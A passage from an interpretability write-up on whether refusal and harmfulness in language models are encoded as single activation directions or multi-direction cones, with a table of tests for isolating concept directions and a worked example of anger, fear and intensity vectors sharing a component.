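These results are consistent with several views of refusal. A single direction can be a useful summary for predicting or changing how often a model refuses. The 11 category directions had similar effects on refusal rates, so treating them separately may add little for that purpose.

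Representing a concept with several directions is useful when those directions have different effects that matter, such as changing the reason the model gives for refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) proposed that refusal involves concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a set of directions with no negative weights, so they claim that a whole range of mixtures can produce refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent under intervention. Later layers are nonlinear, so changing the activation along one direction can alter how the model responds to another.

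Noise and incidental differences between datasets can produce several directions, so finding several does not establish a cone or subspace. The dimensions should also recur in new data and have effects that a single direction cannot reproduce.

The directions for harmfulness and refusal may also overlap because the model's representations of the two concepts are linked. This would be unsurprising, since models learn to refuse many requests because they are harmful. If so, making the directions perpendicular would remove part of what the model uses. This view is compatible with either of the others, since two related concepts can each have a useful direction and still share a component.

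### Tests that would support isolation

No single experiment can establish isolation, but several tests together can rule out the main alternatives:

| Test | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the concepts independently | The labels occurred together in the data | Other concepts that still vary with the label |
| Compare separate samples | The directions differ only because of noise | By-products present in every sample |
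| Compare with the nearest other concept | The direction is another tested concept under a new name | A component that both directions share |
| Try random directions from the same subspace | Any direction in that region works equally well | Other effects of the chosen direction |
| Change each concept in turn | The direction affects all tested concepts alike | Effects that nobody measured |

To vary harmfulness and refusal independently, a dataset needs to include harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. These exceptions need to resemble the usual cases in other ways, such as topic and wording, or the new direction may represent those differences instead.

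Each concept should be compared with the nearest other concept from a long list, because an unrelated concept is too easy to separate from it. For example, "warmth" should be compared with "empathy" before "grammatical tense". The separation also has to exceed the noise, as it clearly did in *From Stories to Features* but barely did for happiness and surprise in the Moshi study.

Random controls should come from the subspace under study and be applied at the same steering strength, because random directions in the full residual stream usually have too little effect to provide a strong test. If random mixtures of several refusal directions changed refusal as much as any one of those directions, there would be little reason to single that one out.

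Researchers should intervene on each direction separately and measure the effect on every tested concept. Each direction should have a large effect on its own concept and little effect on the others. They should also match the strength of the interventions, for example by comparing side effects when each intervention changes its own concept by the same amount. Otherwise, a direction may seem to isolate its concept only because intervening on it has little effect on any concept.

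### Distinguishable directions can still share a component

Passing these tests for two concepts doesn't guarantee that either direction is isolated. Suppose a, b and c are perpendicular unit vectors for anger, fear and emotional intensity. If the angry and fearful examples are all more intense than the neutral ones, the measured directions might be

a + 0.5c and b + 0.5c

The cosine between the anger and fear directions is only 0.2. With enough data, separate samples would reproduce each direction almost exactly, so the two would be easy to tell apart. Adding either direction could raise its own emotion without raising the other. But both interventions would also increase intensity, which would account for 20% of each direction's squared length.

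To separate anger from emotional intensity, a researcher would need calm and intense examples of both anger and fear, matched with neutral examples of the same intensity, because balancing anger and fear alone would not remove the intensity component. The researcher would also have to measure intensity after steering. If steering along the direction still changed anger but not intensity, that would support the narrower claim that the direction separates anger from fear and intensity.
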